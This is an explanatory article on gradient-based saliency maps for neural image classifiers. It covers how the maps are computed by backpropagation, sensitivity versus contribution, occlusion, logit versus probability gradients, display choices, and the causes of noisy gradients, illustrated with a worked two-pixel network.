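# Gradient-based saliency maps for neural image classifiers: how they are computed, what they share and what they show

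## Saliency maps and the question they answer

A saliency map is a heatmap, usually laid over a photograph, that marks the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's output. (Vision scientists use the same term for maps of where people's eyes land first.) The values in a gradient-based saliency map come from the gradient, which is how fast the classifier's score for one class, such as "rooster", would change if each pixel changed a little. The pixels with the highest rates of change are brightest.

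People make saliency maps because a classifier with millions of internal numbers doesn't show how it reached an answer, and a correct answer can depend on irrelevant features of the image. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A heatmap with its bright pixels on the snow would help a developer catch that. Gradient maps also take little computation, since one backward pass through the network yields a value for every pixel, and they require no change to the model. Researchers have built many variants on the plain derivative, and they still disagree about how faithfully any of the maps reflects the model. Both the variants and the disagreement depend on what a derivative measures, which is narrower than "the important pixels" suggests.

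### From pixels to class scores

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes a greyscale image as a grid of numbers from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. An image classifier is a function that takes these numbers and returns a score for each possible class. The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and sorts it into one of 1,000 classes.

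The network's layers lie between its input and its output. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. This function is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(z, 0), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In a convolutional network, the standard kind for images in this literature, many units share one small set of weights, called a filter, which the network applies at every position in the image. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. A convolutional layer still computes weighted sums, but most of its weights are tied together or set to zero. Training fixes the weights, and a saliency map describes the trained model.

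The last layer produces one number per class, called the logit or class score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one: P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k), where S_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes.

A saliency map can explain either a class's logit or its probability, and the choice matters because the probability also depends on the other classes' logits. Suppose two classes have logits of 7 and 5, which gives the first a probability of 0.88. If the second logit drops to 3, the first class's probability rises to 0.98, although its own logit has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) encountered this problem in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they searched for artificial images that a network would assign strongly to a class. A search for a high probability can succeed by lowering the other classes' logits,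 so they searched for a high logit instead, and they also used the logit for their saliency maps.

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) shows how the choice between logits and probabilities affects a heatmap. In one example, the top three classes for a photograph of an elephant were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three logits looked much alike, because the same features count towards each kind. The maps for the three probabilities differed, and showed that the ears separate one kind from the others. Both sets of maps are legitimate, but they explain different quantities. From here on, S(x) means the logit of the class being explained for the image x. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a recent survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), uses the same convention.

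A network small enough to work by hand will be useful throughout. It has two pixels, x1 and x2, two hidden units and one logit:

S = 3·ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1) − 2·ReLU(x2 − x1)

For the image x = (1, 2), the first unit receives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and outputs 3. The second receives 2 − 1 = 1 and outputs 1. The score is 3·3 − 2·1 = 7.

### When the weights are the explanation

Suppose a classifier has no hidden layers and its score is a weighted sum, S(x) = w·x + b, with one weight in w for each input value and a bias b. Such a model hardly needs a separate explanation, because its weights already describe how each pixel affects the score. A pixel with a weight of 0.5 raises the score by 0.5 for each unit of brightness, on every image and at every brightness, and a pixel with a weight of zero has no effect. The weights can also be arranged into a picture. Johnson (2022), in lecture slides on linear classifiers,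 calls this picture the template of the class and points out that the template for "horse" has two heads. This happens because the same weights have to work for horses facing left and horses facing right.

Researchers in medical imaging have long plotted the weights of linear classifiers, but Zintgraf and colleagues, citing earlier critics, warn that even these plots can mislead. A pixel may carry a large weight only because it helps cancel noise in another pixel. The weights then describe the model correctly but reveal little about where the disease shows in a brain scan.

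A deep network has no single w. Close to one image, though, it behaves almost as if it had one, and this is the step that carries the linear idea over. The first-order Taylor expansion approximates any smooth function near a point by a linear one. For a small change d to the image x,

S(x + d) ≈ S(x) + w·d, where w = ∂S/∂x, evaluated at x.

The vector w is the input gradient. Each entry is the partial derivative of the score with respect to one input value, and the entries play the same role as the fixed weights in the linear model. Unlike those weights, the gradient depends on the image as well as the class. For a network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs, the approximation is exact if the change is too small to switch any ReLU on or off, because the network is linear between switches. In the two-pixel network at (1, 2), both ReLUs are on, and they stay on as long as x1 is less than x2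 and 2x1 + x2 is greater than 1.

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009; journal version 2010), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed using the gradient to explain classifiers of any kind. Their "explanation vector" is the gradient of a class probability at one data point. An entry is positive if raising that feature would raise the probability and negative if raising it would lower the probability, and the entry's size measures how strong the effect is. In one test, they trained a model to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations, then looked at the derivative with respect to the number of epoxide groups in the molecule, a structure known to make compounds mutagenic. The derivative was positive for almost all the epoxide-containing compounds outside the steroid family and slightly negative for almost all the epoxide-containing steroids, a difference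 that a single set of weights for the whole model could not have shown. Chemists already knew that steroids were immune to the effect.

Baehrens and colleagues ran their image test on 16-by-16-pixel scans of handwritten digits, using a classifier that separated twos from eights. The classifier did not output probabilities, so they differentiated a smooth approximation of it, which disagreed with the original on 2% of the test digits. For a two, the largest entries of the resulting vector often lay on the strokes that an eight has and a two lacks. Adding those strokes turned some of the twos into eights.

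Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to deep networks. They trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, and justified using the derivative with the linear model and the Taylor expansion, much as above. Its magnitude, they wrote, indicates which pixels "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most", and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique. The general practice, known as sensitivity analysis, is older than either paper. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) traces it to uses of machine learning in medical diagnosis and ecological modelling.

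### Sensitivity and contribution

The explanation vector for the "two" was large at the missing strokes, where the scan had no ink. This is useful for finding out how to turn the digit into an eight, but much less useful for finding out which pen strokes led the classifier to label it a "two".

An attribution is a number that a method assigns to an input value to express its importance to one output. Wang and colleagues point out that the task has no unique solution, because there is one score to explain and as many unknowns as input values. A method therefore needs a definition of importance, and the main candidates are sensitivity and contribution, the two readings in the digit example. Sensitivity is how much the score changes when an input value changes slightly. Contribution is the share of the score credited to an input value, compared with a situation in which that value is absent.

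Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investment example to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. An investor's capital in ten years will be C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums placed in two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar returns almost ten times as much in the second investment as in the first. If the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, C is $115,000, of which the first supplies $105,000 and the second $10,000 (the paper misprints the second figure as 1,000). The second investment therefore ranks well ahead in return per dollar, but the first ranks well ahead in the total amount it supplies. Because the model is linear, the derivative is exact everywhere, and approximation error cannot explain the reversal.

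The contributions in the example also depend on a hidden assumption. Saying that the first investment supplied $105,000 compares the actual portfolio with one in which the investor had put in nothing. This reference input is called a baseline, written x′. For images, it is often a black picture that represents the absence of information. The contributions change with the baseline. If the investor would have placed $95,000 in the first investment anyway, only the last $5,000 counts, so its contribution falls to $5,250, which is less than that of the second investment. The derivatives remain 1.05 and 10 for any baseline.

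By the same arithmetic, the weights of a linear classifier only partly explain the model. They give the sensitivity of its output to each pixel, but a pixel's contribution also depends on its brightness. Relative to a black baseline, the contribution is the weight times the brightness, so a black pixel contributes nothing, however large its weight.

Montavon, Samek and Müller illustrate the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis addresses what makes an image more or less a car, while most people who ask for an explanation want to know what makes it a car. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the example of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. They argue that a sensitivity map would highlight the flowers, because changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and raise its score, even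 though yellow flowers are no evidence of a rooster. The example conveys the idea imperfectly, because painting in the hidden part of the bird is a large, coordinated change to many pixels, and the derivative covers only very small changes. Whether the flowers have large derivatives depends on the network, so the argument alone cannot establish that they do.

### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion measures something close to a contribution without calculus, by covering part of the image, running the classifier again and seeing how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across test photographs and recorded the output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still in view. In a picture of a car, the classifier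 depended most on the wheel.

Ancona and colleagues use a stripped-down version that replaces one input value at a time with zero. The attribution of input i is then S(x) − S(x with x_i set to 0), which makes zero the baseline. The two-pixel network needs only a few evaluations:

| Input (x1, x2) | First unit passes on | Second unit passes on | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the image | 3 | 1 | 7 |
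| (0, 2), first pixel covered | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| (1, 0), second pixel covered | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 0), both covered | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Covering the first pixel lowers the score by 8 points, covering the second lowers it by 4, and covering both lowers it by 7, which is less than covering the first alone. In a linear model, the joint loss would equal the sum of the separate losses, which is 12 here. The losses don't add up this way because a ReLU that has already fallen to zero cannot fall further, so the effect of covering one pixel depends on whether the other is also covered. Occlusion correctly measures the effect of each removal, but these effects are not shares of the score.

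The other drawback is time. Covering the pixels of a 224-by-224 image one by one takes 50,176 extra runs of the network, while the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. Larger patches require fewer runs, but the number can still be high. Zintgraf and colleagues replaced each patch with ten plausible fillings in turn instead of a grey square, and needed 20, 30 and 70 minutes per image for three well-known networks of the time. Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues timed plain occlusion on newer hardware in *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), using a network that looks for prostate cancer in microscope slides. Occlusion took 26.87 minutes for one slide of 1,499 tiles, while a single-pass method that takes derivatives at an inner layer of the network took 2.20 minutes. Switching to the single-pass method cut the time for all 87 of their slides from 3.3 days to 2 hours.

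Occlusion and the derivative also measure different things. Occlusion shows the actual effect of a large change to the picture, but the result depends on the size of the patch and what fills it. Ancona and colleagues found that small patches gave scattered maps and that only larger ones brought out the main subject of the photograph. A grey square also adds four sharp edges that the original scene did not have, so some of the fall in the score may be a response to the square. The derivative avoids these problems because it needs no patch, but it describes changes far too small to remove anything from the picture.

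## Computing the derivative and drawing the map

The most obvious way to get a derivative is to raise one input value by a small step h, run the network again, and divide the change in the score by h. This is the method of finite differences. In the two-pixel network, raising x1 from 1 to 1.01 increases the score from 7 to 7.08, a slope of 8. Raising x2 from 2 to 2.01 increases the score from 7 to 7.01, a slope of 1. The method is as slow as occlusion. It needs one run for the original score and another for each input value, so two pixels take three runs and the 150,528 input values of Zeiler and Fergus's network would take 150,529.

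The size of h is also a problem. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) explains that a large h gives a poor approximation to the derivative, while a tiny one makes the computer subtract two nearly equal numbers and lose most of the significant digits. Deep-learning software avoids both problems with automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each elementary operation in the program and produces derivatives that are exact apart from rounding.

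### One backward pass for all the pixels

A network is a chain of layers, and each layer has a Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. By the chain rule, the input gradient is the product of these matrices, transposed:

∇S = J₁ᵀ · J₂ᵀ · … · J_Lᵀ · v

Here J₁ belongs to the layer nearest the image, J_L belongs to the layer that outputs the logits, and v is a vector with a 1 for the explained class and 0 for every other class. Starting the multiplication from either end gives the same product, but the amount of computation differs.

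Forward mode starts at the image. Each pass follows a change in a single input value through all the layers and gives the derivative for that value alone, so a photograph needs as many passes as it has input values. Reverse mode starts at the score. It multiplies v by J_Lᵀ, then multiplies the result by the next matrix down, and so on to the image. At each layer, the result is a vector with one number per unit, the derivative of the score with respect to that unit. At the image, the units are the input values, so a single pass gives all their derivatives.

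The saving comes from reusing intermediate results. A pixel can affect the score only through the units it feeds into. Once the computer has calculated how strongly the score depends on one of those units, it can use that number for every pixel connected to the unit, without repeating the calculation through the later layers.

Baydin and colleagues report that, for a function with a single output, finding the whole gradient in reverse mode typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function, and always less than six times as much. They also timed the methods on a thermodynamics formula. With 50 variables, reverse mode took about twice as long to find the gradient as the formula took to evaluate, forward mode took 7.7 times as long, and finite differences took 28.6 times as long. Between 8 and 50 variables, the ratio for reverse mode barely changed, while the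 other two kept rising.

The backward pass requires extra memory. It cannot begin until the forward pass has computed the score, and it uses some of the intermediate values from the forward pass, so the software has to store them.

This machinery already existed when researchers began to draw saliency maps. Training a network uses reverse mode, called backpropagation in that setting, to differentiate an error with respect to the weights. Baydin and colleagues note that people often cite Linnainmaa's 1970 work as the first published description of reverse mode, and that Rumelhart and colleagues made backpropagation famous in 1986.

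### The rule for each layer

In practice, the software never writes out the Jacobians. Each type of layer has a short rule for turning g, the vector of derivatives with respect to the layer's outputs, into the derivatives with respect to its inputs. Simonyan and colleagues list the rules for the convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers of their network, and the rule for linear layers follows from ordinary matrix calculus.

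| Layer | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | computes Wx + b | computes Wᵀg |
| Convolution | slides a filter over the image | slides the flipped filter over g |
| ReLU | turns negative values into zero | keeps g where the input was positive, puts zero elsewhere |
| Max-pooling | keeps the largest value in each small window | sends g to the position of that largest value, zero to the rest |

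For each input, the linear rule multiplies the derivative at every output by the weight connecting the input to that output, then adds up the products. The bias b drops out because it does not change with the input. Convolution is a special case. In lecture slides on convolutional networks, Batra writes a one-dimensional convolution as a matrix whose rows contain the same three weights, shifted one place to the right each time. The transpose has the same banded pattern with the weights in reverse order, so multiplying by it is also a convolution.

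A ReLU passes the derivative back unchanged if its input was positive, and sets it to zero if its input was negative, because a small change in a negative input doesn't affect the output. Max-pooling, which many convolutional networks use to shrink the image between layers, passes on only the largest value in each window, so only that value's position receives a derivative. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the DeconvNet, Zeiler and Fergus's earlier method for visualising a network's units, follows the same rules except at the ReLU.

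For the two-pixel network at (1, 2), the forward pass stores the inputs to the hidden units, which are 3 and 1. Both are positive, so both gates are open. The backward pass then takes three steps:

1. The derivative of the score with respect to itself is 1. The output weights are 3 and −2, so the derivatives at the outputs of the hidden units are 3 and −2.
2. Both gates are open, so the derivatives below the ReLUs are still 3 and −2.
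3. The first pixel has a weight of 2 into the first unit and −1 into the second, which gives 2·3 + (−1)·(−2) = 8. The second pixel has a weight of 1 into each unit, which gives 1·3 + 1·(−2) = 1.

The gradient is (8, 1), as the finite differences suggested, and one backward pass produced both entries.

### One set of weights for each region

The brightness values 1 and 2 appear nowhere in those three steps. The forward pass used them to decide which gates were open, and after that only the weights mattered. Any other image that opens the same gates has the same gradient. The two-pixel network has four combinations of open and closed gates, and each one reduces it to a linear formula:

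| Active units | Where this holds | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | x2 > x1 and 2x1 + x2 > 1 | 8x1 + x2 − 3 | (8, 1) |
| First only | x2 ≤ x1 and 2x1 + x2 > 1 | 6x1 + 3x2 − 3 | (6, 3) |
| Second only | x2 > x1 and 2x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 2x1 − 2x2 | (2, −2) |
| Neither | x2 ≤ x1 and 2x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The same holds for ReLU networks of any size, including those with max-pooling or average-pooling layers. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) find the formula at a given image by noting which ReLUs are off, replacing their rows in the weight matrices with zeros, and multiplying the resulting matrices together. Each row of the product is the gradient of one output. The gates stay as they are while a set of linear inequalities holds, so the region in which the formula applies is a convex polytope, a shape with flat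 sides. A saliency map of such a network is therefore a picture of the weights that apply in the region around the image.

The gradient reliably predicts the effect of a larger change only while the image stays in the same region. In the earlier occlusion test, covering the first pixel moved the image from (1, 2) to (0, 2), which is in the same region, so the score fell by 8, as the slope of 8 predicts. Covering the second pixel lowered the score by 4, although a slope of 1 over a distance of 2 predicts a fall of 2. The fall was larger because the second unit switches off when x2 drops to 1, and the slope is 3 from there to 0.

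Real networks have far too many regions to list. Sattelberg and colleagues explain that the largest possible number grows exponentially with the number of layers. Not every combination of gates can occur, though. One of their example networks has two ReLUs but only three regions, because the fourth combination would need the sum of the inputs to be both at least 0 and at most −1. The number of regions along a line through the input space is also much lower than the worst case. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, under mild conditions, the average number of regions on such a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons. With hundreds of thousands of neurons, the gradient could still change many times between two photographs that look alike, which is one possible source of the noise in the maps.

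On the border between two regions, the score has a kink and therefore no derivative. The all-black image of the two-pixel network is such a point, because the second unit receives exactly 0. The rule in the table treats a ReLU with an input of 0 as off, so the software returns a gradient of (0, 0) there. A photograph seldom falls exactly on a border. Networks that use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, including most vision transformers, have no flat-sided regions, and their gradient changes gradually from image to image. The backward pass works the same way for these networks.

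### Logit or probability

So far the backward pass has started from a logit. It can also start one step later, from the probability, in which case softmax is simply one more layer to pass through. The derivative of p_c with respect to its own logit is p_c(1 − p_c), and with respect to another class's logit it is −p_c·p_j. Multiplying each of these by the gradient of its logit and adding them up gives

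∇p_c = p_c (∇S_c − Σ_j p_j ∇S_j)

The sum is the average of the gradients of all the classes, including c, weighted by their probabilities. Brightening a pixel therefore raises the probability of class c only if it raises that class's logit by more than it raises the average logit.

The difference can turn a map upside down. Give the two-pixel network a second class with the logit T = 7x1 − x2. At (1, 2), T is 5 and S is 7, so the first class has a probability of 0.88. The gradient of T is (7, −1), and the formula gives

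∇p = 0.88 · 0.12 · [(8, 1) − (7, −1)] ≈ (0.11, 0.21)

The first pixel affects the logit eight times as much as the second pixel does, but it affects the probability only half as much. It raises both logits at nearly the same rate, so it does little to favor one class over the other.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue that people who ask why a classifier chose a class usually mean why it chose that class over the others, which makes the probability the right thing to differentiate. They rearrange the formula to make the comparison visible:

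∇p_c = p_c (1 − p_c) (∇S_c − Σ_{j≠c} α_j ∇S_j), where α_j = p_j / (1 − p_c)

Each rival class is now weighted by its share of the probability not assigned to class c, so the runner-up usually dominates the comparison. The factor p_c(1 − p_c) is the same for every pixel, so it changes the size of the gradient values but not the pattern of the map. It is about 0.1 when p_c is 0.88 and about 0.001 when p_c is 0.999, so the raw probability gradient is usually tiny everywhere when the classifier is very confident.

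Wang and Wang tested the two choices on nine convolutional networks and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They changed every pixel by a tiny amount, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. Following the probability gradient raised the probability and the accuracy most, while changes in the logit did not correspond to changes in either. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility Review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test with their own code and also found that the logit gradient raised the logit, while the probability gradient raised the probability and the accuracy. They also found errors in the published update equations, and learned from Wang and Wang that the pixel changes had been three times as large as the original paper reported.

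A small step along a quantity's gradient raises that quantity, so the probability gradient was likely to raise the probability more than the logit gradient did. The useful finding is that the two gradients differ so much in ordinary networks that raising a class's logit is a poor way to raise its probability.

In one of Wang and Wang's examples, the classifier was given a photograph of a black-footed albatross but assigned "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "albatross" only 0.221. They drew two heatmaps for "albatross" from an inner layer of the network, one from the logit and one from the probability, and blurred the areas that each map marked as evidence against the class. This should have raised the probability of "albatross". It rose to 0.835 with the map from the probability, but fell to 0.013 with the map from the logit. As with the three kinds of elephant, the logit map had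 marked shared features, some of which count more towards the fulmar.

The logit is still the right choice for some questions. Wang and Wang also found that maps of the logit are better at locating the object, and a developer who wants to know which parts of a picture the network counts towards "albatross" has no reason to subtract the gradient for "fulmar". The probability suits a question about why one class beat another. Many people who look at a saliency map do not know which of the two was differentiated. *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on these methods by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), defines the class score as either one. PyHealth and MONAI, two software packages for medical AI, can produce different plain gradient maps for the same network and the same scan, because PyHealth differentiates the probability and MONAI the logit.

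### The method in code

Deep-learning libraries already contain the backward rules, so a program for a saliency map is short:

```
put the network in evaluation mode
x = the image, preprocessed as in training
tell the library to track derivatives for x
S = network(x)                     # forward pass: one logit per class
c = the class to explain           # often the one with the largest logit
g = derivative of S[c] by x        # backward pass: same shape as x
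M = maximum of |g| over the colour channels
t = 99th percentile of M
draw min(M, t) / t                 # 0 is black, 1 is white
```

Most mistakes at this step produce a different map rather than an error message. One example is leaving the network in training mode. In that mode, dropout layers switch off units at random, so the map changes each time the program runs. Batch-normalisation layers rescale values by the average and spread of the images in the same batch, so the map of one photograph depends on the others processed with it. In PyTorch, a widely used library, the command eval() fixes both problems. An answer on the PyTorch forum, under the question *Does gradients change in Model.eval()?*, explains that eval() leaves derivatives on, although people have assumed otherwise from its name, and that a separate setting, no_grad, turns them off. Programmers often wrap ordinary predictions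 in no_grad to save memory, and a saliency program built on such code has no derivatives to work with.

PyTorch tracks derivatives for a network's weights by default but not for its input, so a program has to turn on tracking for the image. PyTorch also adds each new gradient to the one already stored. If a program computes maps for several classes from one image without clearing the stored gradient, every map after the first shows the sum of its own gradient and all the earlier ones.

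PyHealth processes a batch of images by adding up their scores and running a single backward pass from the total. The model must be in evaluation mode, so that no image affects another image's score and each receives only its own gradient. In training mode, batch normalisation makes each score depend on the other images in the batch, so an image's gradient also includes its effect on their scores.

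For most classifiers, preprocessing software subtracts an average from each pixel value and divides the result by a standard deviation, often a different one for each colour. The gradient above refers to these rescaled values. To get the gradient for the original brightness values, the programmer has to divide it by the same standard deviation, which can change the balance between the colours.

### From numbers to a picture

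For a colour photograph, the backward pass produces three signed numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, but a heatmap shows only one brightness per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each number and kept the largest of the three. Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023) remark in *A Matter of Attitude* that taking the maximum may seem arbitrary, but that almost every later paper on saliency maps has done so. Xplique, a software library for explanation methods, does the same. Captum, another library, takes the absolute value by default but returns the channels separately.

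Suppose a pixel's derivatives are 0.5 for red, −0.6 for green and 0.1 for blue. The maximum rule takes the largest absolute value, 0.6, so the pixel may well be bright. Adding the three derivatives gives 0, which would make it black. Both results are correct, because the score depends on the pixel's colour but doesn't change if all three channels brighten by the same small amount.

Taking absolute values removes the distinction between pixels that would raise the score if they were brighter and pixels that would lower it. Ancona and colleagues left this type of map out of their comparison of methods for that reason. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that whether to keep the sign depends on the images. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the digit is always white on black, so a positive derivative consistently means evidence for the class. On ImageNet, absolute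 values gave them clearer pictures. They suggest this is probably because the sign depends on the surroundings. The derivatives for a ball, for example, would be positive if it were white on a dark background and negative if it were dark on a bright one.

Keeping the sign creates a display problem. If the derivatives run from −4 to 4 and the software stretches them over a grey scale, a pixel with no influence comes out mid-grey, which, Llorente and colleagues point out, makes it look moderately important. They instead draw two maps, one of the positive derivatives and one of the negative. To compare these with the standard map of absolute values, they blacked out pixels in order of importance and recorded how often the classifier kept its original answer, averaged over the whole procedure. A lower figure means that the answer changed sooner. For a network trained on small photographs of ten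 kinds of object, the figure was 0.23 with the absolute map and 0.11 with the positive map. For a much stronger network on larger photographs, it was 0.49 and 0.37. But blackening a pixel lowers its value, and where the derivative is positive, this also lowers the class score, at least for small changes. The absolute map also includes pixels whose darkening raises that score. The test therefore confirms that the sign carries information, but it doesn't show that the positive map is better at finding the pixels that matter.

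Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, use green for positive values and red for negative ones. They noticed that negative values often sit beside positive ones along the same edge, probably because the network detects edges, and that these negative values only add clutter. Occasionally, a whole object is negative because it is evidence against the class. Since the two cases can't be told apart in advance, they recommend showing experts both colours at first and dropping the red only if it proves redundant.

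The next step is to choose a brightness scale. Gradients usually contain a few values far larger than the rest. If the largest is drawn as white, the map may be almost entirely black, as Smilkov and colleagues warn. They avoid this by capping values at the 99th percentile, which makes about 500 pixels equally white on a 224-by-224 image.

Sundararajan and colleagues measured the effect of capping on a photograph of a fireboat spraying water, using a relative of the plain gradient called integrated gradients. The uncapped map showed some of the water jets on the left but not those on the right, and nothing of the boat. It looked much like a map of the top 500 pixels alone, which held only 7.7% of the total attribution. To cover three quarters of the positive total, the map would have had to show pixels 25 times weaker than the strongest one, which would look black on a screen with 256 levels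 of brightness. Capping at the 99th percentile cut the ratio between the strongest and weakest of these pixels from 25 to 5 and made them all visible. Over 63 images, two other gradient-based methods had the same long tail of weak values. It took about 150,000 of a million pixels to reach 80% of the total.

They also showed capped and uncapped maps of a retinal scan to two eye doctors. The classifier had correctly found severe damage from diabetes, but the uncapped map left out many of the small haemorrhages that specialists use for the diagnosis. Both doctors preferred the capped version. A doctor who saw only the uncapped map could wrongly conclude that the network had missed lesions that the brightness scale had hidden.

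Scaling each map by its own largest or 99th-percentile value also means that the same brightness can represent different amounts of influence in different images. A photograph in which no pixel has much influence gets a map as bright as any other. Comparing maps across images or networks requires either one fixed scale or the unscaled values.

Papers do not always report these choices. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated Wang and Wang's work, their measurements were close to the originals, but their heatmaps had much larger negative areas. They suspected that the display method differed but could not check, because the original paper did not describe it.

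### The 2013 localisation test

Simonyan and colleagues cut ten overlapping or mirrored sub-images from each photograph, computed a map for each and averaged the ten maps. To test whether the bright areas fell on the object, they entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, in which a program names the objects in a photograph and draws a box around each. The program may make five guesses per image, and a guess counts only if both the name and the box are right.

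Simonyan and colleagues expected the maps to pick out only the most telling part of an object, such as an animal's head, so they didn't draw the boxes from the maps alone. They used the maps as a starting point for a program that separates an object from its background by colour. The program took pixels in the top 5% of the saliency map as samples of the object's colours, and pixels in the bottom 30% as samples of the background. It then extended the two areas over the rest of the image, and the box went around the largest connected piece of the object. They did this for each of the five classes that the network ranked as most likely.

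The method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner of the challenge, which was trained on images with boxes already drawn on them. Simonyan and colleagues' network was trained on images labelled only with class names, but it still did better than their entry from the year before, which was trained with boxes and had an error rate of 50.0% on the same data. Some of the errors came from the network's classifications rather than the maps, because an answer with the wrong name is an error even if the box is right. On a separate set of images, the right name was missing from the network's five guesses 17.7% of the time.

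The result was good evidence that the gradient of a network trained only to name objects also carries information about where they are. It is harder to tell how much the gradient contributed, because the colour program could turn a few well-placed bright pixels into a full outline. The challenge also rewarded maps for marking the object whether or not the network had relied on it, so a faithful map of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would have scored badly.

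## Noisy gradients and averaging over perturbed images

Plain gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled. In Smilkov and colleagues' map for a photograph of a gazelle, the bright pixels match the animal only roughly, and many seem scattered at random. The usual remedy is to average the maps of many slightly altered copies of the image. We need to know where the speckle comes from to judge whether averaging repairs the map or replaces it with a map of something else.

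### Why the derivative jumps

In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within a region and jumps at the border. In the two-pixel network at (1.99, 2), both units are on and the gradient is (8, 1). Raising the first pixel to 2.01 turns the second unit off and changes the gradient to (6, 3). The score rises only from 14.92 to 15.06, but the derivative for the second pixel triples.

Smilkov and colleagues plotted this effect for one pixel. They added faint random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a photograph and moved in small steps along the straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The two images looked identical to a human, and the network classified every image between them correctly, but the pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue fluctuated widely. The plot shows them as fractions of the largest entry in the whole gradient at each step, so the fluctuations were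 large even relative to the strongest derivatives in the image. If other pixels behave the same way, a map made from a single image records each derivative at an arbitrary point in its fluctuations, and neighbouring pixels may have different values.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied how the problem grows with depth. It used untrained networks with random weights, a single number as input and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar values. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

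Their explanation treats a derivative as a sum over all the paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on, and nothing otherwise. Suppose each unit is on for half of all inputs, and on for both of two given inputs a quarter of the time. Half of the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other, so a path through L layers that contributes for one input has a 1/2^L chance of also contributing for the other. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that the correlation between the two derivatives is also 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers. In residual networks, where skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, the correlation falls much more slowly. With batch normalisation and suitable rescaling, it falls only in proportion to 1/√L.

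These results hold for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the effect. The coin-toss assumption also fits two unrelated inputs better than two nearly identical photographs, which would activate mostly the same units. The theorem makes rough gradients in deep ReLU networks unsurprising, but it does not show how much of the speckle in a trained classifier's map comes from this effect.

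### Patterns left by pooling and strides

Some of the speckle is too regular to come from random jumps. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found a checkerboard pattern in gradients that had passed back through max-pooling. The pattern arises because max-pooling passes the derivative back to only one position in each window, whereas average-pooling spreads it evenly. Strides can have a similar effect. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, it covers every other pixel twice and the rest once, so the backward pass adds up more terms for some pixels than for their neighbours.

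Muzellec and colleagues measured the pattern by splitting gradients into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are broad patches of light and dark, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. In ResNet50, a widely used residual network, the share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling layer as the gradient passed back toward the image. The same jump occurred in an untrained copy, and the pattern changed markedly when they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling. This part of the speckle therefore comes from the network's design, regardless of what it has learned.

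They went on to argue that the high frequencies carry no information. They filtered these frequencies out of the gradient and used what remained to predict how the score would respond to small changes in the image. The predictions were almost as good as those from the full gradient, and much better than those from a shuffled or random one. But this holds only for the changes they tried. A filtered gradient generally doesn't give the exact effect of a small enough change to a single pixel, as the full gradient does.

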